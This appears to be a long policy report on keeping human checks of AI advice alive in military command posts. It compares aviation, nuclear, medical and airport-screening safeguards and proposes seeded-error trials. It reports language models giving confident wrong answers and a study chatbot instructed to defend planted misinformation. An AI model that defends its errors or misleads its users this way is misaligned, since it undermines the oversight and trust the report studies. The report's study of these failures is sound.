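Pilots still resisted the automatic system fiercely, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), which dates the system's development to 1983 or earlier. The 15 test pilots interviewed by Lyons and colleagues trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its record in tests, its familiar manoeuvre, and the two arrows on the display that move together as the system gets closer to acting.

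Those pilots had helped to develop the system, so they may have liked it more than most pilots would. Ho, Sadler and colleagues later interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). Lyons told Air University that pilots had learned to appreciate that the system could save their lives and that "it does not interfere very often". None of these accounts gives figures for how often pilots switch it off.

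Auto GCAS has clearly survived and spread. The 12 saves involved 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin's head in Israel gave the same totals, as minimums, when announcing in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get the system. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy plans to install the system on two of its own jets.

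Auto GCAS removes a step from the pilot's work, whereas a design that slows users down adds one. Its success is good evidence that people keep a safety system that rarely bothers them, but it isn't evidence that they will tolerate one that stops them to ask a question. Auto GCAS also solves an easier problem, because software can calculate when an aircraft will hit a mountain but can't calculate in the same way whether a paragraph about a convoy is true.

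A targeting tool could use the same late threshold for a few plain mistakes, such as coordinates that fall on a building marked as a hospital on a current map. Blocking only those mistakes would seldom interrupt a careful officer, but it would let most wrong advice through.

Supporters of the system also had to overcome some decision-makers' belief that good pilots don't crash. Koltai and colleagues report that supporters presented it as an improvement in combat as well as safety, because combat systems tend to get money first. A designer who wants a commander to keep an added question may likewise have more success by promising fewer wasted strikes rather than less automation bias.

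### Two people and the threat of punishment

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons adds a burden, but the American military has kept it for decades. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires at least two authorised people to be present for any task in certain areas, called no-lone zones. Each must know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a mistake or an unauthorised act promptly. Leaving one person alone with the opportunity to tamper counts as a violation, even if that person touches nothing. Service members who break the rules can face punishment under military law.

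A unit may depart from the rule only if the safety rules for a particular weapon allow it, or if an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of the weapon. Under the instruction, war plan exercises specifically do not count as emergencies, so crews can't get used to dropping the rule in training.

The same instruction does relax a different check when time is short. Crews normally verify the seals on nuclear-armed aircraft before and after any work near them. During a real or exercise alert, they must skip the check beforehand and do it afterwards. The Air Force decided in advance which check to postpone and until when, so hurried crews don't have to improvise. A command post could plan its own checks the same way, although checking a target after a strike can only prevent later mistakes.

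Later policy maintains the pressure to follow procedure. The *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (Department of Defense, 2024) still refers to two-person control teams and forbids departures from established procedures except in an emergency. The U.S. Air Force (2023) requires its major commands to log deviations from nuclear safety requirements and review them every year. Bases in Europe and Africa must also carry out at least two spot inspections a month.

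These designs require a lot of staff. Keeping one person at a post day and night takes about four people working 40-hour weeks, and keeping two there takes more than eight, before allowing for leave. Staff must also qualify as reliable. In the mid-2010s, some units rejected 40 to 50 per cent of the people assigned to such posts, and each rejection could leave a post empty for another 60 to 90 days.

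For a targeting cell, the drawback could be delay. In the earlier queue example, two reviewers who split the work could absorb the added 30 seconds, but if they had to review every item together, the average time would be 87 minutes.

Inspectors can see whether two people are in a room, but not whether both are paying attention. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews had failed to make checks that would have revealed the warheads. Even where the military enforces its rules most heavily, people in peacetime stopped taking required steps seriously.

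A second person may also be less help against bad software advice than against tampering. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested this in a flight simulation in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss problems the automation did not flag. Someone watching a colleague handle a weapon can check each action against a written procedure, but two officers reading the same persuasive summary have no such standard.

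### What it costs to block a doctor's order

Software can enforce a step without a second person by blocking the user from continuing. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a hospital trial that randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a group with such a block or a comparison group. The block appeared when a clinician tried to combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. The researchers called it "nearly" a hard stop because clinicians had a limited way around it.

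With the block, clinicians gave up the order after 57 per cent of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5 per cent (20 of 148) in the comparison group. Clinicians counted as giving up the order if they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

The trial ended early because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. At the comparison group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders anyway, so the block stopped roughly 85 more, or about 21 for each harmful delay. These figures are not enough to show whether patients were better off overall, because many of the 85 risky combinations might have done no harm.

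Researchers were watching these patients closely and ended the trial because of four delays. A commander might switch off a block after learning that it had even once delayed support to troops under fire. A hard stop in a command post would therefore need someone on every shift who could lift it within a minute or two and had enough information to judge when to refuse. If that person approved every request, the block would add delay without preventing mistakes.

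### Surgical checklists on paper and in practice

Surgical checklists rely more on leadership and habit than on force. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items and requires the team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues studied a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). After the hospitals introduced it, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent. But the study compared each hospital only with its own past, so other improvements may have contributed.

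Ontario later introduced checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and complications hardly changed. The drop in deaths could be due to chance, but the results are also compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death.

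One possible explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. In *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues reported this at a children's hospital. The hospital's records for 142 operations listed the pre-incision part of the checklist as complete every time, but observers in the operating room saw teams carry out an average of four of its 13 checks, and no team did all of them. In terms of the earlier chain of probabilities, staff seldom did the step in earnest even though it was always switched on.

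Leadership may explain some of the difference between hospitals. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that helped them introduce the checklist and get staff to use it properly. Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues report in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) that the death rate after surgery at these hospitals fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent over three years, while it rose slightly at other hospitals in the state. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme probably have more committed leaders to begin with, so it is hard to credit the checklist alone, but the result is consistent with the idea that leaders matter.

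A surgeon can show that the pause before an operation matters by stopping to listen. A chief of operations could do the same by asking at each briefing which assumption in the software's plan worried the staff most, and changing the plan when someone had a good answer. Analysts would then see their answers used, which never happened in the brigade that abandoned the Army's sensor tool. But surgical teams usually know when the next operation starts and can make the pause routine, while urgent targets can appear at any time.

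### Asking only when the software has doubts

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has looked for a way to slow users down without questioning them about everything. *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* describes a programme to develop software that recognises when to slow down a conversation with an AI system, particularly when the stakes are high. The software would track what each side seems to assume, estimate the consequences of possible actions and prompt the user to reconsider, with questions such as "Have you explored other options?"

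With some funding from the programme, Dey, Sun and colleagues built a dialogue system that estimates where it has made a mistake and can ask the user about it (*Know Your Mistakes*, 2025). They tested it on requests such as booking a hotel or a train in Cambridge. After each message, a language model lists what the user wants, such as a cheap hotel in the west of town. The model can leave out a requirement, add one the user never mentioned, or record the right kind of requirement with the wrong detail.

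Dey and colleagues added a second output to the model that estimates the probability that the user has specified each of 30 kinds of requirement. The system treats an item the model has listed as a possible invention if its probability is below 10 per cent, and an item the model has left out as a possible omission if its probability is at least 50 per cent. It can then correct the list itself or ask the user to confirm.

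The table shows how often the whole list was right after a message, for three language models.

| Model | Ordinary training | With error estimates | Corrects itself | Asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64.3% | 67.1% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Mistral | 65.9% | 68.6% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemma | 62.1% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

Training the model to estimate its errors made it more accurate even before it corrected anything. Asking the user then raised Llama's accuracy by another 3.7 points, but because nearly a third of its lists had been wrong, this reduced the number of flawed lists by only about a ninth. Asking was also barely better than letting the software correct itself, which takes none of the user's time. On these results, a busy command post would have little reason to prefer asking the user.

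Another language model, GPT-4o mini, stood in for the user and answered "Agree" or "Disagree". Dey and colleagues suggest that a real, cooperative person might do better, because people know what they meant. But an officer in a hurry might just press "Agree". The experiment shows that software can aim its questions at some of its own mistakes, but it did not measure whether the questions make people less likely to over-trust the software.

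The main weakness of this approach is that a confident wrong answer triggers nothing, and Dey and colleagues note that language models are generally overconfident. Their method also looks only for missing or invented items, so it would not detect an entry of the right kind with the wrong value. Such errors were a minor problem in hotel bookings, but in a target summary, one wrong digit in the coordinates could be the most dangerous mistake.

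Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 summaries are wrong and the model assigns low confidence to only 20 of them. The question would then appear for 40 per cent of the errors. If the other rates in the earlier calculation stayed the same, officers would catch 9 per cent of the errors (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09), half as many as before. They might also start to assume that a summary without a question is sound, and read the other 30 wrong ones less carefully than if the software had never shown any questions.

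A headquarters could reduce this problem by also asking about a random sample of confident answers, or by basing the trigger on something other than the model's confidence, such as how much harm a mistake would do. With a trigger based on harm, a planned strike beside a school would get a second look whatever the model's confidence.

### Watching the user instead of the model

Another possible trigger is the behaviour of the person reading the advice. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they worked with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The researchers measured how much of the misinformation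 affected the final answers.

The researchers divided the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. Of the 154 groups, 54 passed consistency tests, and 18 of those were clearly associated with high or low over-reliance. The researchers described five patterns based on these 18 groups.

People who over-relied on the chatbot while planning the trip copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful users did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They also tended to read the task closely at the start. In the ranking task, over-reliers went back to the chatbot for each decision, while others read its answer and then worked by themselves. When summarising the article, over-reliers moved roughly between prominent parts of the page, while careful users edited specific passages.

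In the fifth pattern, some over-reliers paused for a long time before asking the chatbot anything, then accepted its answer. This is a warning for designers who use a delay as their added step, because the pause alone did not protect these people.

Command-post software could use such signs to ask for a second look when, for example, an officer pastes a whole paragraph into an order without opening any of its sources. This could work even when the model was confidently wrong. But Liu and colleagues found correlations and left testing a live detector as a later step. Their participants, mostly young people from two universities, also behaved differently across tasks, so a detector built for one kind of staff work might fail on another.

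Combat would make the signs harder to interpret. An experienced officer who already knows the sources may paste a paragraph quickly for good reason. If the staff all worked faster during an attack, a detector calibrated in quieter times could produce most of its nuisance alarms when they had the least time to deal with them. Officers could also learn to scroll through a source for a few seconds to avoid the question.

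### Checking before the clock starts

Staffs can avoid some of the delay in combat by doing the check during planning, when they can review fixed targets, list the places that forces must not strike, and decide which kinds of AI advice need a second reader. Auto GCAS similarly relies on work done in advance. Test pilots determined how early is too early for the system to take control years before operational pilots used it, and the terrain data was already on board.

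The facts behind military advice change more often than mountains move. The table is based on the assumptions that 1 per cent of fixed sites change between military and civilian use each year, and that mobile launchers stay in place for a random time averaging one hour, as in the earlier queue example.

| Time since the check | Fixed sites whose use has changed, out of 400 | Launchers that have left |
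|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Almost none | 95% |
| 90 days | 1 | Practically all |
| 1 year | 4 | Practically all |
| 10 years | 38 | Practically all |

Staff can sensibly check a fixed site a month before a strike, but a check of a launcher's position is of little use after a few hours. They could give each check an expiry time that suits what they checked, after which the software would block the target until someone renewed the check.

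This works only if analysts renew the checks steadily. At 15 minutes a site, reviewing 400 sites every 90 days takes about eight hours a week, and 4,000 sites would need two full-time analysts. If a command leaves the work until war is near, thousands of checks expire together, and commanders have to leave out sites or override the block, much as they did before the Minab strike.

Staff can check only part of a language model's advice in advance. They can verify the documents the model will draw on, but not its summary, which the model generates only when someone asks for it. Even if every source is correct, the summary may leave out a date or confuse two units. An officer has to catch such mistakes after the model has answered, when there may be little time.

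### Could training do the job instead?

Some of these difficulties would disappear if officers learned to question AI advice without a prompt from the screen. Officers keep a trained habit when they move to a new post or their software is updated. Kahn counts training among the ways armed forces control how people use a system. The West Point cadets' low rate of over-trust is encouraging, though training may not be the cause.

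Fighter pilots are among the most thoroughly trained people in any military, yet flying working aircraft into the ground was the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. Training can't help an unconscious pilot, so these crashes are an unfair test of whether it can teach an officer to doubt a summary. But they do show that skill is a poor reason to leave out a safeguard, especially against failures that people don't notice in themselves.

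Experiments on automation bias are a fairer test. In the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, people trained specifically about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but they were no better at noticing problems the automation missed. Training may therefore help users catch a false statement in a summary more than it helps them notice that the summary leaves out an important report.

Seeing an automated aid fail also seems to help. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. This suggests having command post officers practise with a language model that makes realistic mistakes, rather than only telling them that such mistakes happen.

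No experiment here shows how long the benefit lasts in a war. In Vance and colleagues' phone study, students knew which apps to reject but rejected far fewer of them after three weeks. Lessons about a particular model's mistakes could also go out of date when the Pentagon replaces that model, perhaps within months.

Training does not avoid the delay either. If it persuades officers to spend 30 seconds checking each source, the queue grows as much as if the software had required the check. Training saves time only if officers learn to check faster or to choose better what to check. The delay would also be harder to see, because the software would not record when an officer decided to look again or stop looking.

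Training helps most when it makes an added step easier to do properly. A crew that has practised finding the weakest assumption in a plan can do it faster when the software prompts for it, and knows why the prompt is there. Exercises would have to include the step at full pace, with the same rules for postponing it as in war. If instructors switch it off to fit more targets into the day, they teach the staff to drop it first.

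## How to test whether a design survives

An exercise that runs the added step at full pace can also show whether the step survives. Software logs can supply much of the evidence for the four factors in the earlier chain of probabilities, but testers must know which advice was wrong. The surest way is to plant errors in the advice and track what happens to each one.

### What to record

| Factor | What testers record | What could mislead them |
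|---|---|---|
| Fires on wrong advice | Share of seeded errors that trigger the step | Planted errors may be easier to detect than real ones |
| Still switched on | Settings, waivers and software version when each error appears | Staff may be working outside the software |
| Done in earnest | Seconds spent, text entered, sources opened | People can wait or type without thinking |
| Changes the decision | Share of errors caught with the step and without it | Officers catch some errors anyway |

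Testers need to know how the software was set when an error reached an officer, because a monthly average hides what happened on the busiest nights. They should also compare the orders a headquarters issued with the items that passed through the software, to see whether staff worked around it. The settings log of the brigade that went back to Excel for its sensor requests could have shown no problems even though the brigade had stopped using the tool.

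Logs can record in detail how people do the step, although they can't prove that anyone was thinking. Liu and colleagues used a browser extension that recorded the length of each copied or pasted passage, every deletion, each switch to another window and any pause of more than three seconds. Command-post software could also record whether an officer opened the source and whether a typed reason repeated the previous one.

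The result for this factor also depends on what testers count as earnest. Suppose the step is on for 72 seeded errors and officers catch 18. If any answer of ten words or more counts, testers might find 60 earnest answers, of which 30 per cent led to a catch. If the officer must also have opened the source, they might find only 24, of which 75 per cent did. The first result suggests that the question needs rewriting, and the second that officers need a reason to take it seriously. Testers should therefore choose the definition before they see the data.

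To find out whether the added step changes decisions, testers need a comparison group that sees the same seeded errors without the step. They also need to count how often each group rejects sound advice. Some of the seeded errors should be omissions, such as a valid target that the software has filtered out.

### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it, in *One year later*, to a 1964 discussion of people who monitor radar. With threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the software shows at once whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. The software records every hit and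 miss.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence on the method. It covers 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About 3 per cent of bags carried a false threat. The airport also sent people through with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79 per cent of these items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding a real item. The scores therefore give some indication of skill, although screeners did better on projected threats than on real ones.

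Unrealistic images may explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34 per cent to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Seeded errors in a language model's summary could look just as odd if testers invented them, so it would be better to reuse mistakes the model has actually made. Liu and colleagues also instructed their chatbot to defend its planted errors when people questioned it, which kept the errors in place but may have made the test harder than ordinary use.

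It is less clear whether projection makes screeners better. Airports use it partly because people tend to miss things they rarely see, and false threats let screeners see threats more often. The average score at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had started recognising the images.

Screening is also a simpler task than reading a summary, because a screener only has to decide whether a bag contains a prohibited item, while a summary can be wrong in dozens of ways. On a live targeting system, a missed seeded error could lead to a strike, so testers would have to limit seeded errors to exercises or to work that someone is certain to hold back before anyone acts on it.

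American airports have had trouble keeping the test running. The Federal Aviation Administration introduced projection in late 1999 and shut it down immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for fear of delays and panic, according to *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Two years later, officials were only starting to bring it back. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that airports changing to new X-ray machines had later turned projection off for long periods because of software problems. In fiscal 2013, nearly 14 per cent of airports sent in no results, and headquarters had no process for checking whether results had arrived. A military command could easily stop planting errors in the same way when a war begins or a new model arrives.

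### How many errors are enough

Suppose that officers catch 15 of 30 seeded errors in an exercise. The obvious estimate is 50 per cent, but a small sample leaves a wide range of other possibilities. Wilson's formula gives a 95 per cent interval:

> [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.5), n is the number of errors (30), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval is 0.5 ± 0.17, or about 33 to 67 per cent, so the exercise can't distinguish a step that misses two-thirds of errors from one that misses a third.

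The table's last column assumes that a cell handles 20 items an hour day and night, as in the earlier queue example, and that 3 per cent of them contain a seeded error.

| Errors caught | 95 per cent interval | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 33% to 67% | 2 days |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% | 1 week |
| 150 of 300 | 44% to 56% | 3 weeks |

Comparing two groups requires even more errors. If officers with the step caught 15 of 30 errors and officers without it caught 9 of 30, the step would seem to raise the catch rate by 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about minus 4 to plus 44 points, so the step might have no effect. Detecting a true difference of this size four times out of five would take about 90 errors in each group.

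These figures are calculated as if every error were an independent test, which overstates their precision. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who over-rely early in a session usually do so later, so five errors shown to one officer provide less information than five shown to different officers. If six officers handled five errors each and each officer's results were moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2), the 30 errors would be equivalent to only about 17 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 28 to 72 per cent.

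Scores for individual officers would be even less reliable. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener to sort screeners roughly into stronger and weaker performers, and more for decisions that affect someone's job. A commander who reprimanded an officer over three missed errors would mostly be punishing bad luck and would give other officers a reason to find out which errors were planted.

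### A longer trial with something to lose

Short trials tend to make a design look better than it is. Users find a new question interesting for the first few days, and people behave better when they know they are being watched. The students in Vance and colleagues' phone study became much less careful over three weeks, a decline that a two-day trial would have missed. Most exercises also have no penalty for delay. An officer loses nothing by spending a minute checking if the launcher in the scenario stays in place until it is struck.

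A better trial might run for four weeks with 16 similar staff cells. Testers would draw lots to choose eight cells to get the added step, assigning whole cells rather than individual officers because colleagues share settings and copy one another's habits. Targets in the scenario would leave after a while, and commanders would have to answer for those that got away as well as for strikes on the wrong building.

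The cells would handle ten items an hour in the first week, 15 in the second, 20 in the third and ten again in the last. That week would show whether officers who had switched the step off under pressure switched it on again. A few cells would stay at ten throughout so that testers could separate the effect of a faster pace from that of growing tired of the question. Airport data suggest that pace affects performance quickly. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on security screening, cites a study in which screeners under a high workload detected fewer projected threats after ten minutes.

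Throughout the trial, officers could switch the step off and commanders could waive it, without penalty. A trial that locks the setting can't measure whether the step stays on. The testers would stay out of the room as far as possible and read the logs afterwards.

With one 12-hour shift on each of 20 working days, a cell would see up to about 100 seeded errors. Even if results within a cell were only slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), those 100 errors would give only as much information as about 17 independent ones, and adding more errors could never raise that number above 20. With eight cells in each group, the test could detect a difference of about 18 percentage points. To detect a smaller difference, the military would need more cells.

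Getting sixteen staffs for a month would be hard. GenAI.mil's managers could answer part of the question more easily by giving the step to a random few thousand of its two million weekly users and tracking how long they kept doing it. That would measure habituation well, but mostly among people doing paperwork.

### What recent staff experiments measured

The American military has run several experiments with AI in staff work since 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two at the Army War College. In a July 2025 war game, the organisers at first discouraged a team from using AI. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan, a system running GPT-4o on a classified network, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed this half an hour into play, and one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said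 it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay in correcting the plan.

Asking people to start without AI resembles a forcing function, but it did not stop this team from becoming attached to the software's answer. This was only one team, though, and the article does not describe how much work it had done before using Donovan.

In the other exercise, students wrote policy proposals on a Chinese cyber-attack, and neither they nor the software mentioned Taiwan. The facilitator noticed the omission only at the end. Testers who seeded only false statements would miss this kind of failure. Wilcox and Metcalf, who argue against handing staff planning to AI agents, call their own evidence anecdotal.

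In the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies and military programmers spend two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in the second sprint, software that matched weapons to targets produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent five seconds on each solution would need about 25 minutes to look through one tool's solutions to one problem.

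In the third sprint, the tools planned whole courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97 per cent of the best tools' plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. This compares the best software with typical human work, but the gap is still large and a good reason to want the software in a command post. The figures don't show what the operators did with the other 3 per cent. If they approved those plans as readily as the rest, only the software's accuracy protected them from bad plans.

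Operators who arrived sceptical came to trust the tools during the event. That trust may have been reasonable given how well the tools worked, but only a record of what the operators did with bad plans could show whether they were starting to trust the tools too much. The organisers monitored the output and saw no hallucinations, meaning confident false statements. If they had checked 100 outputs and found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. A test without false statements also does not show whether operators would notice one.

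The 2026 reports also concentrate on speed and workload. After a two-week event in May that combined several tools, John Ohlund, the Air Force colonel in charge, reported "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" while analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). At a later sprint, researchers collected data on the workload of a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

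Wilcox and Metcalf report no logged overrides or disabled features, and neither do the published accounts of the Air Force sprints. The Air Force's human-performance researchers may have unreleased logs of these. The Air Force accounts also don't mention any step designed to slow users down, so there may have been nothing to switch off. Future events may need to test steps before the final decision. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes an arrangement in which the computer sorts and ranks the recommendations and a person makes only the final decisions. Testing that arrangement would require planting errors among the options the computer ranks last.

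### Fewer independent testers

The Air Force team that promotes these tools also leads the experiments on them. That is normal for early development, but airport tests show why an independent team should check the results. GAO reports that when an outside contractor repeated covert tests at 40 American airports in 2015, screeners did worse than when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that word of the local tests had been getting out. The gap narrowed after headquarters discussed the findings with the airports.

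For military systems, much of that outside checking falls to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff of 94. The memorandum described the work to be dropped as redundant or not required by law. The services have their own test organisations, which supply most of the people for field trials. But if DOT&E put one observer in each of the 16 cells, testing one feature of one program would occupy about a third of its remaining staff for a month. The later request to cut its funding by two-thirds would make such a trial even harder to run.
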